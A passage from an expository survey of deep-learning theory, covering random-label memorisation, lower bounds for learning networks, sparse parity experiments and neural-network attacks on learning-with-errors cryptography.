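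The weaker class has one layer of nonlinear units and outputs their weighted sum. The richer class also clips that sum to between 0 and 1. Clipping helps because a weighted sum can easily approximate a quantity that falls steadily with distance, and clipping turns a steep fall into a nearly sudden drop.

For certain distributions of inputs with d coordinates, any algorithm that returns a network from the weaker class needs time exponential in d to get the squared error below a constant times 1/d⁴. With the clipping, gradient descent reaches any chosen error in polynomial time, even though it trains only the output unit and leaves the hidden units at their random starting weights.

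The limit of 1/d⁴ is tiny even for moderate d, so this version of the result makes little practical difference. Safran and Lee also give distributions for which ordinary gradient descent on the weaker class can't get below a fixed error in less than exponential time. These results all concern one very simple target. Safran and Lee also discuss work by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz on targets that a deep network can represent but where gradient descent makes no progress because the slope of the loss is almost zero. Whether a richer class helps therefore depends on the target.

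### Fitting random labels

Even if larger networks are easier to fit, we might expect them to predict badly, since they can fit almost anything. One network that can classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 1,649,402 parameters, or about 53 million bits at 32 bits each. Random guessing is wrong 90% of the time on these images. To guarantee even that error rate for this network, the Occam bound requires about 41 million training examples, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

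Classical theory also has subtler measures of a function class's *capacity*, or how flexibly it can fit data. The best known is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the central theorem. If the capacity is finite, enough examples ensure that every function in the class has nearly the same error on the sample as on new inputs, whatever distribution the examples come from. No number of examples guarantees this if the capacity is infinite. A larger capacity requires more examples, and large networks have far too much capacity for the bounds to be useful.

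One could still hope that the networks training actually finds belong to some much smaller class. The random-label experiment that Liang recounts tested this. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same networks on CIFAR-10's true labels and on random ones, with the same optimiser and settings. These are the results without *regularisation*, meaning techniques that are supposed to discourage overfitting:

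| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

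The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. According to a forum post on the experiment, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

A bound on the gap between training and test accuracy can't explain why these networks predict well if it depends only on the function class and the optimiser. Both were the same in the two runs, so any such bound must be at least as large as the gap with random labels, which is about 90 percentage points. It therefore can't guarantee a small gap for the true labels.

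Regularisation doesn't explain the difference. Without two common techniques, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, Inception still reached 85.75% test accuracy. Adding both raised it to only 89.05%.

Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the optimiser's implicit bias. In linear models, stochastic gradient descent finds a solution with small weights, and many later explanations also say that training prefers simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that classical theory had a theorem connecting the simplicity of a *class* to good predictions, while nothing comparable exists for the simplicity of an individual trained network. Small weights don't reliably indicate good predictions either. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a linear model with larger weights made fewer errors on new inputs.

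A bound can avoid the random-label argument if it depends on the labels or the trained weights, as some later bounds for language models do. But a developer can't calculate such a bound before training. For a sufficiently wide network, theory can guarantee in advance that training will fit the data, even if the labels are random.

### Lower bounds that hold at any width

Blum and Rivest's theorem applies to proper learning, where the learner must use the three-unit network. Some lower bounds also cover improper learning, where the learner may use a different model, so they apply however wide the learner's network is.

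Livni and colleagues review bounds of this kind for small targets with one hidden layer. No efficient learner can predict well on every such target under every distribution of yes-or-no inputs if certain cryptographic problems are hard, or if the random logic puzzles that Daniely and colleagues studied are hard. Limiting the size of the target's weights can help. If the absolute values of the incoming weights of each smooth, S-shaped unit add up to at most a constant L, a polynomial-time method can learn targets with one hidden layer. But the bound on its running time already involves the 55th power of the number of inputs when L = 3. If L can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, learning is hard again.

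Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) showed in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that learning can be hard even when the inputs are better behaved than the ones in these proofs, as real inputs usually are. Their target function adds up a hidden subset of the n inputs and passes the total through a wave-shaped function. A network with one hidden layer can compute this with roughly s√n units, where s controls how sharply the wave rises and falls. To make good predictions, the learner has to find the subset, and waves based on very different subsets are almost uncorrelated.

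They proved that learning these targets takes a number of statistical queries exponential in n, even to do slightly better than always predicting the same number. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The inputs are independent and come from a *log-concave* distribution, such as a bell curve or a uniform distribution over an interval.
- Each reply is only as accurate as an average over about s²n random examples. For a learner with larger batches, one can choose a sharper wave.
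- The queries are smooth, so a small change in an example can't make the value of a query jump.

The result assumes nothing about the learner's architecture. In experiments with n = 50, 100 and 200 inputs, Song and colleagues trained networks with up to four hidden layers and between 4n and 8n units per layer on 50,000 examples. They tried several step sizes and batch sizes. Once s√n exceeded about 5, the best network did no better on new inputs than a constant prediction.

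The assumption of smooth queries matters more than it seems to. Vempala and Wilmes later found that, without it, a learner can use statistical queries to get the target's description one bit at a time if labels are exact real numbers and any two possible targets give different labels with probability one. This works because a single example then identifies the target, and a query can involve any amount of calculation. Gradient descent does not learn this way. Song and colleagues can drop the smoothness assumption if the labels have limited precision, which also prevents this trick.

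Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a bound that does not require the queries to be smooth. The inputs follow a bell curve, the labels contain no errors, and the target is a ReLU network of polynomial size with two hidden layers. A statistical query learner needs either more than polynomially many queries or extremely precise replies to get the squared error below a certain inverse power of the number of input variables.

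The proof starts from a function of yes-or-no inputs that is hard to learn, such as parity. The sign of each bell-curve number serves as one bit. A ReLU network can't switch abruptly at zero, so it may get the bit wrong for numbers very close to zero. An extra part of the network suppresses the output whenever this might happen. Anyone with labelled bit strings can turn them into labelled bell-curve examples for this network, so an efficient learner for the network would also learn the original function. The cheating trick fails because any two of these networks give the same output on a substantial share of inputs.

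Like other bounds on statistical queries, this one doesn't cover methods that examine individual examples. To cover those, Chen and colleagues use *learning with rounding*, the problem of detecting secret numbers behind rounded results of modular arithmetic. If no algorithm can solve this problem in slightly more than polynomial time, then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all these two-layer targets to the same accuracy.

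Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks with a fixed number of layers remain hard to learn even if the learner can choose any input and see the exact output. With the same access, an efficient method can learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer. If the learner only receives examples whose inputs are drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the known efficient methods for one hidden layer need extra assumptions about the target network. In 2022, Chen and colleagues left open whether learning is hard without those assumptions.

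## Sparse parity: a problem where the price of success is known

Sparse parity is a learning problem whose lower bound gives a rough idea of how much computation a particular instance will take. We can count the possible answers, and that count is roughly the amount of computation that methods working like gradient descent need to find the right one.

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as a light bulb wired to n switches. Only k of the switches work, and flipping any one of those toggles the bulb. In each example, the learner sees random positions for all n switches and whether the bulb is on. It has to find the k working switches. If we write each switch's position as +1 or −1, the label (whether the bulb is on) is the product of the positions of the working switches, which form a hidden set S. This is the *(n, k)-parity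 problem*, and it is called sparse when k is much smaller than n.

### No credit for a partly correct guess

Suppose the working switches are 4, 17 and 32, and a learner guesses that only 4 and 17 work. Two of the three are right, so we might expect the guess to predict the bulb better than chance. But flipping switch 32 always changes the bulb and never changes the prediction. The guess is therefore right on exactly half of all inputs. The same argument applies to any two different sets, because some switch must belong to one and not the other. Parities over different sets are therefore uncorrelated:

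average of (parity over S) × (parity over S′) = 1 if S′ = S, and 0 otherwise.

A learner that only measures the accuracy of its guesses can't tell a near miss from a guess with no correct switches at all.

With 50 switches, there are 19,600 possible sets when k = 3 and 15,890,700 when k = 6. Identifying the right set takes about 14 bits of information when k = 3 and 24 when k = 6, and each label provides at most one bit. A wrong set matches a random example half the time, so 21 examples are enough to eliminate every wrong set with 99% probability when k = 3, and 31 are enough when k = 6. The problem therefore requires few examples, and nearly all the computation goes into searching for the right set.

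*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the statistical query bound for this problem. If a learner makes T queries with tolerance τ, T/τ² must be at least of order n^k. The proof resembles Szörényi's argument from the first section. Because parities are exactly uncorrelated, a reply of zero eliminates at most 1/τ² of them.

With a tolerance of 0.1, each query eliminates at most 100 sets, and the problem with k = 6 takes about 159,000 queries. With a tolerance of 0.01, about 1,600 queries could be enough, but each query then needs about 10,000 examples to estimate an average that precisely, compared with about 100 at a tolerance of 0.1. In both cases, the number of queries times the number of examples per query is about 16 million, the number of possible sets.

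For a fixed k, the number of sets grows roughly in proportion to n^k. A thousand times as much computation therefore makes the largest solvable n ten times as large when k = 3, but only twice as large when k = 10. With n fixed at 50, the same increase is enough to go from three working switches to six.

Exhaustive search comes with an advance guarantee on both the amount of computation and the chance of success. For n = 50 and k = 6, a program that tests every set on 31 examples will finish after at most 15,890,700 tests and have a 99% chance of identifying the right set. Neural networks don't test sets one at a time, so we need experiments to find out whether they can solve the problem with a similar amount of computation.

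### Networks pay a similar price

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on problems with 10, 20 or 30 switches, of which two, three or four worked. Six of the networks had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units. Eight had a single hidden unit with an unusual response, such as a wave or a zigzag, and one multiplied several weighted sums together. Each training step used fresh random examples, in batches of between 1 and 1,024. They also tried three loss functions and three ways of choosing the random starting weights.

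Every combination succeeded. The number of training steps grew roughly like n raised to the power of k times a small constant, as we would expect from the lower bound. However, the standard was lenient, since a combination counted as successful if at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps, using the best of four step sizes. A simplified *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, was less reliable. It needed batches of at least 16 examples and Adam, a more elaborate optimiser.

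These are also small problems. With 30 switches and k = 4, there are only 27,405 sets, so an ordinary program could test them all almost instantly. But the networks had no advance information that only a few switches worked. There are about a billion possible sets of any size among 30 switches, and the random starting weights did not favour small ones. Even so, training took much longer when more switches worked, and it was never as slow as a search through all billion sets would have been.

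One network with 100 hidden units learned a problem with 50 switches and k = 3 even when 49% of the labels were flipped at random, though training took much longer.

In nearly all of these experiments, accuracy stayed close to chance for most of training and then rose quickly to 100%. Barak and colleagues proved that this must happen in a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each covering its own group of switches. If k is at least 3, the share of training time the network spends with an error above 49% approaches 100% as n grows. In wide networks whose units raise their weighted sums to the kth power, however, the error fell steadily from the start.

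### Progress that accuracy doesn't show

Barak and colleagues found evidence against random search as the explanation for the long flat stretch. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should finish very early, but none of their million runs did. They also found that the training time depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which random examples the network saw.

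Their explanation starts with a single ReLU whose weights all equal 1, so that it is on when most switches are up. To update a switch's weight, gradient descent multiplies the label by the switch's position and averages the product over the examples for which the unit is on. If the switch works, its position cancels out of the label, so the product is the parity of the other k − 1 working switches. If it doesn't work, the product is the parity of k + 1 switches. Whether most switches are up is slightly correlated with the parity of a small set of switches, and less so with the parity of a larger set, so gradient descent changes the weights of working switches slightly more.

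Barak and colleagues call this difference a *Fourier gap*. We can calculate it exactly for 51 switches with k = 4. The average push is about 0.0011 for a working switch and 0.00007 for any other, while the value from a single example typically varies by about 0.7. It takes nearly 400,000 examples to shrink the noise in the average to the size of the stronger push. That is more than the 249,900 possible sets of four switches, so the network doesn't escape the lower bound.

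This also explains how a network can make progress when partly correct guesses earn no credit. The unit responds to all the switches at once rather than guessing a set, so its gradient contains a tiny amount of information about each one. But accuracy stays at chance until the weights of the working switches have outgrown the others.

Barak and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. For even k, the width depends only on k and the desired accuracy, and the number of steps does not grow like n^k. This is still consistent with the bound, because each batch must contain at least on the order of n^k log n examples, which moves the computation from the number of steps to the size of each step. The proof also requires starting weights of +1 or −1. It doesn't cover the ordinary starting weights and small batches that worked in the experiments.

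A developer can sometimes detect this kind of hidden progress without knowing the answer. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. If the pushes are only noise, this change grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A consistent push makes it grow in proportion to the number of steps, so it eventually exceeds what noise would produce. In their experiments, this measure distinguished real training from training on random labels while the accuracy was still flat. However, a developer can't use it to predict exactly when the network will succeed.

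Forecasts from smaller problems would also have underestimated the training time, which grew faster at larger n than the power law fitted to small n. Barak and colleagues suspect that this happens because the weights drift while evidence about the gradient is still accumulating, which changes the gradient itself. A developer couldn't have predicted this from the lower bound, which gives only a minimum. Barak and colleagues suggest parity as a simple model of the abrupt gains seen in language models, but all their experiments used artificial data.

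### What a wider network buys

If training were random search, a network with a thousand times as many hidden units would make a thousand times as many guesses at once and finish about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues tested this with 30, 40 and 50 switches and k = 3, using up to 3 million hidden units. Beyond a certain width, extra units mainly prevented unusually slow runs and did not make the typical run any faster.

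Those networks got fresh examples at every step. Edelman and colleagues studied the more common situation in which a network trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset. They write the statistical query bound as a trade-off between four resources. For some parity, training learns nothing about the target, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

(r × T) / (τ² × δ) ≤ half the number of possible sets.

Here r is the number of parameters, T is the number of steps, and τ is the error in the gradient. Making the error that small takes roughly 1/τ² examples, so 1/τ² stands for the amount of data. The fourth resource is luck, because a learner that only needs to succeed with a small probability δ can use less of the other three. A developer can therefore meet the requirement with a larger network, longer training, more data or more failed attempts.

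This trade-off describes how the required resources grow, but it is far too loose to predict whether a given run will succeed. The largest problem on which Edelman and colleagues trained networks had 300 switches and k = 4, so half the number of sets is about 165 million. Their smallest network for it had about 3,000 parameters and trained for up to 100,000 steps. Multiplying these gives 300 million, even before counting the data. The bound therefore allows every run in their experiments to succeed, yet many failed.

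A wider network can learn from fewer examples because it is more likely to include a hidden unit that starts with a useful set of connections. Suppose four of 100 switches work, and each hidden unit is initially connected to 25 switches chosen at random. About one unit in 310 is connected to all four working switches. For that unit, the problem involves only 25 switches instead of 100. Edelman and colleagues show that the number of examples needed to pick out the working switches is then of order 25³ rather than 100³, or 64 times fewer. A network with several hundred units will probably contain such a unit, and training can then build on it.

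However, total computation does not fall. In this example, the network needs about 310 times as many units to cut the data by a factor of 64, so each pass over the dataset takes about five times as much arithmetic. This is worthwhile if examples are scarce and computation is plentiful.

Edelman and colleagues proved a full training guarantee for networks that start this way, as long as each unit is connected to enough switches. They also analysed units that start with fewer than k strong connections. If all of these connections lead to working switches, the unit has fewer left to find. For this case, they showed only that one training step produces a part of the network that approximately computes the parity. They did not prove that further training makes the whole network use it.

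They then carried out about 200,000 training runs, with 50 to 300 switches and k = 3 or 4. The networks had between 10 and 100,000 hidden units and trained on between 100 and a million examples. A run succeeded if its test error was at most 10% within 100,000 steps. For each setting, they counted the successes in 50 runs:

- Making the network wider never reduced the success rate by more than chance would explain. At some dataset sizes, it raised the rate from 0% to 100%.
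- Wide networks could learn the parity perfectly from far fewer than n^k examples.
- Starting each hidden unit with only two nonzero weights worked better than the usual dense starting weights.
- With barely enough data, some networks fitted the training examples early and learned to predict new ones only much later, a pattern known as *grokking*.
- More data sometimes made things worse. At certain dataset sizes, networks failed even though they succeeded with both less data and more. Edelman and colleagues do not explain this, but found that it depends on the penalty on large weights.

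They also tested whether luck was responsible. After training a network with 100 hidden units on 50 switches with k = 5, they kept only the five units with the largest weights, reset these to their starting values and trained them again. The five units learned quickly, while most groups of five units with new random weights did not.

Width also seems to help on at least some real data. On 16 standard tabular datasets, such as credit records and physics measurements, wider networks generally predicted better, especially when training data was scarce. When trained on the full datasets, the best networks had lower error than the best random forests (a popular method based on decision trees) on seven, tied on one and had higher error on eight. Edelman and colleagues call these comparisons preliminary.

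### Are some parities easy?

The statistical query bound shows that every algorithm has trouble with *some* parity. It doesn't rule out that a particular parity is easy, such as the one in which every switch works. But in practice networks fail on that one too, even with a moderate number of switches.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) explains why. It considers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and starting weights drawn from a bell curve, trained by gradient descent with a little random noise added at each step. The loss is 0 for a useless network and −1 for a perfect one, and a network with k + 1 hidden units can reach −1. The paper proves that for any fixed parity over enough switches, the loss almost certainly stays within e^(−k/18) of 0 unless the number of steps is exponential in k.

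This is because the gradient is exponentially small in k for almost every choice of weights. The added noise is then much larger than the gradient, so training becomes a random walk.

The constants in this theorem are large. For a network with 1,000 hidden units, noise of size 1 and a million training steps, it applies only if at least about 2,200 switches work, so it does not cover the small problems in the experiments above. It also depends on the linear loss and the particular kind of noise, although Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result for a single ReLU with squared loss.

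No fixed parity is hard for every algorithm, because a program that always outputs that parity is correct from the start. The difficulty also depends on the starting weights. If a unit gives all switches equal weight, its correlation with the parity of all d switches can be as large as about 1/√d, which is not exponentially small. Shoshani and Shamir cite earlier work showing that gradient descent can make some progress on parities when both the units and the starting weights are specially chosen.

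### Three ways round the bound

The bound applies to training for longer, restarting more often and widening the network, all of which use more computation. Three other known methods solve parity with far less computation.

If the labels contain no errors, *Gaussian elimination* solves the problem with school algebra. Write 1 for a switch that is up, 0 for one that is down, and let sᵢ be 1 if switch i works and 0 if it doesn't. Depending on how the bulb is wired, its state then tells us whether the number of working switches that are up is odd or even. An example in which switches 2, 5 and 9 are up and this number is odd gives the equation

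s₂ + s₅ + s₉ = 1, where 1 + 1 counts as 0.

Slightly more than n examples usually determine all the unknowns, and solving the equations takes about n³ operations. With 50 switches, that is about 125,000 operations, whether 3 or 25 of the switches work. This is a better algorithm, and the statistical query bound does not apply to it because it combines individual examples instead of using only averages.

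Gaussian elimination breaks down when some labels are wrong, because it works by adding equations together. If 10% of labels are wrong, the sum of ten equations is right only about 55% of the time, and the sum of 25 is right about 50.2% of the time. Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe every algorithm needs about n^(ck) steps, where c is a constant, even when there is very little noise. Several ciphers depend on this assumption, and others depend on the hardness of a similar problem in which the arithmetic is done modulo a larger number q. The networks in the experiments could tolerate noisy labels, so they were presumably not doing a hidden form of elimination.

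A network can also do better if someone chooses its starting weights carefully enough. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The proof uses a network whose starting weights make each training step carry out part of that algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. The starting weights don't depend on which switches work, and the method tolerates a small amount of noise in the gradients.

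This works because the optimiser reads one example at a time. For large batches, Abbe and Sandon prove that the error on new inputs is at least

1/2 − (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here m is the batch size and σ is the amount of noise added to the gradients. J measures the total size of the gradients when the network trains on random labels. C is the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random, which for sparse parity is one divided by the number of possible sets. With 50 switches, k = 6 and J/σ = 10, the error must be at least 34% for enormous batches, whatever the starting weights. For batches of one example, the formula gives a negative number, so it rules out nothing. The later paper by Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, described in the first section, worked out the role of batch size more precisely.

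This too is a better algorithm rather than more computation, since the designer has written the algorithm into the starting weights. Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no obvious practical reason to run an algorithm this way instead of directly. Their theorem matters mainly because it shows that no general argument about gradient descent on neural networks can prove parity hard. A proof of hardness has to make further assumptions, for example about the starting weights, the noise or the batch size.

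The remaining way is to put intermediate steps in the training data. Suppose each example includes the parity of the first two working switches, the first three, and so on up to all six. The learner can find the first two switches by testing 1,225 pairs. To find the third, it only has to test which of the other 48 switches turns the first intermediate result into the second. Finding all six this way takes at most 1,411 tests, instead of 15,890,700.

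In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that intermediate results can have this effect in neural network training. Their theorem covers parity and other problems that split into a moderate number of simple steps, each depending on only a few earlier results. Kim and Suzuki (2024) extended the analysis to a one-layer transformer in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. If the correct intermediate parities are supplied throughout training, the transformer can learn the problem in one gradient update. Without them, gradient methods of limited precision need many updates.

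Changing the inputs can help in a similar way. Barak and colleagues describe work by Daniely and Malach in which the working switches were always all set the same way. The inputs then reveal which switches belong together, and networks can learn the parity efficiently.

In both cases, the learner gets more information, although with unlimited computation it could work out the intermediate results itself, since 31 ordinary examples already identify the right set when k = 6. The intermediate results save the learner that search, but only a person or program that already knows which switches work can write them down.

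## Learning with errors: neural networks trained on a problem built to be hard

In noisy parity, the task is to find which switches work when some of the labels are wrong. *Learning with errors* (LWE) is a similar problem that uses arithmetic modulo a larger number q, so every total wraps round to 0 when it reaches q. An attacker sees many equations in the same n unknown whole numbers, each with a small random error added to its right-hand side. The attacker has to find the unknowns, which together form the *secret*.

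Here is an instance with n = 3, q = 17 and errors of −1, 0 or 1:

5s₁ + 12s₂ + 9s₃ ≈ 15
14s₁ + 2s₂ + 10s₃ ≈ 6
3s₁ + 8s₂ + 16s₃ ≈ 2

The secret is (1, 0, 1). In the second equation, 14 + 10 = 24 wraps round to 7, and an error of −1 changes that to 6. If the attacker knows that every unknown is 0 or 1, only the right secret comes within 1 of all three totals. If each unknown can be anything from 0 to 16, 27 secrets fit, and the attacker needs a few more equations to find the right one.

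The problem would be easy with only the errors or only the modulus. Linear regression could average out the errors if there were no modulus, and Gaussian elimination could find the secret if there were no errors. Elimination fails when there are errors, as it does for noisy parity, because combining equations can make the errors grow. For example, cancelling s₁ from the second equation above requires adding four times the first equation, which also multiplies the first error by four.

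### Why cryptographers trust it

LWE is unusual because mathematicians have tied the hardness of its typical instances to the worst-case hardness of lattice problems. A *lattice* is the grid of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some starting vectors. The best known algorithms for finding the shortest vector in a lattice take time exponential in the number of dimensions. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that an efficient method for solving random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, even on the hardest lattices. Later proofs covered ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that the lattice problems themselves are hard.

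These theorems don't establish how secure a particular system is. Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *SALSA* that the theory calls for errors that grow with √n, which is 32 for n = 1,024. Deployed systems typically use errors with a standard deviation of about 3. Many also restrict the unknowns to small values to save time, but the theorems require more unknowns when each is 0 or 1. If 256 unrestricted unknowns are enough for security, the theorems support using about 2,048 binary ones.

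Designers therefore choose actual parameters by estimating how long the best known attacks would take. Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, describe two sets of standard parameters, both meant to withstand at least about 2¹²⁸ operations:

- *Kyber*, which the US standards institute NIST adopted for exchanging encryption keys, has q = 3,329 (a 12-bit number) and at least 512 unknowns. In the smallest version, each unknown lies between −3 and 3, and about 352 of the 512 are nonzero.
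- *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. With 1,024 unknowns, each −1, 0 or 1, the guidelines allow a modulus of at most 26 bits. A larger modulus makes the problem easier.

Some homomorphic encryption schemes run faster by using *sparse* secrets, in which nearly all the unknowns are zero. One scheme uses a secret with 64 nonzero unknowns out of 32,768. Almost all successful experiments with neural networks have used sparse secrets.

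### Learning to predict the totals

Wenger, Chen and colleagues' attack, SALSA, trains a transformer to predict the right-hand side of an equation from its coefficients, using millions of equations with the same secret. It then uses the trained network to find the secret. One way, which later versions use for binary secrets, is to add q/2 to a single coefficient and see how the prediction changes. The total should move by q/2 if the matching unknown is 1 and stay the same if it is 0.

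The network doesn't have to predict well for SALSA to recover the secret. One of SALSA's two recovery methods can start once 30% of the network's predictions fall within a tenth of q of the right answer, compared with 20% for random guesses.

A proposed secret is also easy to check. Substituting the correct secret into the equations leaves only the errors, which have a standard deviation of about 3. For q = 251, a wrong secret leaves differences with a standard deviation of about 72. A failed attack therefore wastes computation but is very unlikely to return a wrong secret unnoticed.

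With q = 251 and binary secrets, SALSA took about 5 million equations and 46 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs) to find three nonzero unknowns among 128. There are only 341,376 ways to choose three unknowns from 128, so an ordinary program could have tested them all. With 50 unknowns, going from three nonzero unknowns to four increased both the data and the time needed roughly tenfold.

The method failed almost completely on unrestricted secrets. Even without errors, the networks couldn't learn to predict the totals for more than two unknowns. Networks with more layers and units needed fewer examples, but they couldn't handle a third unknown either. Gaussian elimination would have solved these error-free problems almost instantly, so the failure is evidence about this way of training transformers, not about how hard LWE is.

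### Shrinking the coefficients first

Wenger, Chen and colleagues suspected that the networks did poorly on totals that wrap round the modulus. They tested this by drawing the coefficients from only part of the range between 0 and q. For problems with 50 unknowns, the attack could then recover secrets in which about 15 were nonzero, up from four.

An attacker can't choose the coefficients, but can combine equations to get new ones with smaller coefficients. This also combines the errors, which makes them larger. *SALSA PICANTE* (Li, Malhou and colleagues, 2023) used BKZ, a standard *lattice reduction* algorithm, to search for such combinations. It made about 4 million training examples by reducing many random selections from the same 4n equations, so it didn't need the millions of intercepted equations that SALSA unrealistically required.

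PICANTE recovered binary secrets with 31 nonzero unknowns out of 256 in 70 hours, using a 23-bit modulus. There are about 2¹³³ such secrets, far too many to test one by one. It also recovered secrets with 60 nonzero unknowns out of 350 in about 250 hours, using a 32-bit modulus. But these moduli were much larger than SALSA's 8-bit modulus, and a larger modulus makes lattice reduction more effective.

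The next version, *SALSA VERDE* (Li, Wenger and colleagues), improved the preprocessing and extended the attack to sparse secrets with negative entries and other small numbers. It recovered secrets with up to 63 nonzero unknowns out of 512, with a 41-bit modulus. *Salsa Fresca* (Stevens, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) then made preprocessing 25 times faster and cut the number of training examples needed by a factor of ten. It also showed that training a network on other LWE data beforehand reduces the resources the attack needs. It handled 1,024 unknowns with a 50-bit modulus.

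The 2024 benchmark showed that much of this success came from the preprocessing. Lattice reduction shrinks the coefficients of some unknowns, called "cool", but leaves those of the others, called "cruel", almost as large as before. In the benchmark, the networks recovered only secrets with at most three nonzero cruel unknowns. The sum of three unreduced coefficients usually wraps round the modulus at most once, so the networks hardly had to learn modular arithmetic.

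The same observation led to *Cool&Cruel*, an attack that doesn't use a neural network. It guesses the cruel unknowns by brute force and finds the cool ones by regression. On a version of the problem with Kyber's modulus and 512 unknowns, it recovered 11 nonzero unknowns, while the neural attack recovered nine. Both took between 28 and 36 hours on large clusters. But Cool&Cruel needed 100,000 reduced examples instead of 2 million, so its preprocessing used about a twentieth of the computation.

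### More data, repeated data and larger networks

In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) recovered secrets with up to eight nonzero cruel unknowns, where the previous limit was three. They did this by repeatedly showing the network the same training examples, up to 400 million of them, and by improving the regression that finds the cool unknowns.

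These are some of the main results of the neural attacks since 2022:

| Attack | Unknowns | Modulus | Nonzero unknowns recovered | Training examples | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA | 128 | 8 bits | 3 | 5 million | 46 hours on two GPUs |
| PICANTE | 350 | 32 bits | 60 | 4 million, from 1,400 equations | about 250 hours on a cluster |
| Benchmark, Kyber | 512 | 12 bits | 9 | 2 million | 90,000 processor hours and 2,000 GPU hours |
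| Benchmark, homomorphic | 1,024 | 26 bits | 10 | 2 million | 37,000 processor hours and 14,000 GPU hours |
| Alfarano and colleagues | 256 | 12 bits | 14 | 4 million, repeated 15 times | 100,000 processor hours of preprocessing |
| Alfarano and colleagues | 256 | 20 bits | 70 | 100 million, repeated five times | about 10 million processor hours of preprocessing |

The nonzero counts are the best results for each setting, and the attacks often recovered few secrets. In the benchmark's Kyber setting, the neural attack recovered one of ten secrets that had nine nonzero unknowns and six of ten that had six. Alfarano and colleagues also raised the success rate. With a 20-bit modulus and 33 of 256 unknowns nonzero, they estimate that their method recovers 98% of secrets, compared with 33% for VERDE.

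They found that repeated examples can be more useful than new ones. For one secret with 70 nonzero unknowns, they counted how many guesses at the cruel unknowns the attack needed after training, and fitted curves to the results. For 400 million training examples in total, counting repeats, the curves give about 460,000 guesses if every example is new and about 12,000 if the network sees 80 million examples five times each. They haven't yet checked this pattern on other secrets.

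Increasing the network's width from 256 to 1,024 and its number of layers from 4 to 12 did not reduce the number of guesses for any of three secrets. In the original SALSA experiments, tripling the width of one part of the network had cut the data needed by a factor of seven, but that problem had only three nonzero unknowns among 50.

Alfarano and colleagues also trained networks on 64 unknowns without lattice reduction, which shows the effect of extra training more clearly. With three nonzero unknowns, a million examples were enough. With six, recovering the secret despite the errors took 50 million examples shown up to 20 times each, or about a thousand times as much training. The number of possible secrets grows by a factor of about 1,800, from 41,664 to about 75 million. They tried only three secrets of each kind, but the training needed seems to rise much as it does for sparse parity.

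For one of their headline results, they report recovering a secret in which 75 of the 512 unknowns were nonzero, with a 41-bit modulus, but they used synthetic data that imitated the output of lattice reduction. A real attacker couldn't make such data, because calculating the totals requires the secret. With equations that had actually been reduced, they reached 70 nonzero unknowns.

### Lattice methods on the same instances

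At first the neural attacks seemed to beat the standard lattice methods. PICANTE took 70 hours, compared with 230 to 240 for the *primal attack*, which turns the equations into a lattice where the secret appears as an unusually short vector. In the 2024 benchmark, the primal attack recovered no secrets in over 1,100 hours.

But the version in the benchmark didn't take advantage of sparsity. A simple way to do so is to drop some unknowns at random, assuming they are all zero. Suppose 11 of 512 unknowns are nonzero and the attacker drops half of them, leaving 256 to find. The dropped unknowns are all zero about once in 2,300 tries. If the smaller problem is always solvable when the guess is right, about 10,500 tries give a 99% chance of success. With 352 nonzero unknowns, dropping 256 can never work, because only 160 are zero.

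A refined version, *Guess + Verify*, also allows for a few nonzero values among the dropped unknowns. Pulles and Vié (2025) point out in *Accelerating the primal hybrid attack against sparse LWE using GPUs* that standard estimates already predicted that attacks of this kind would break very sparse instances with modest resources. There was no efficient public implementation, so they wrote one. It succeeded significantly more often than Cool&Cruel on almost all the benchmark instances.

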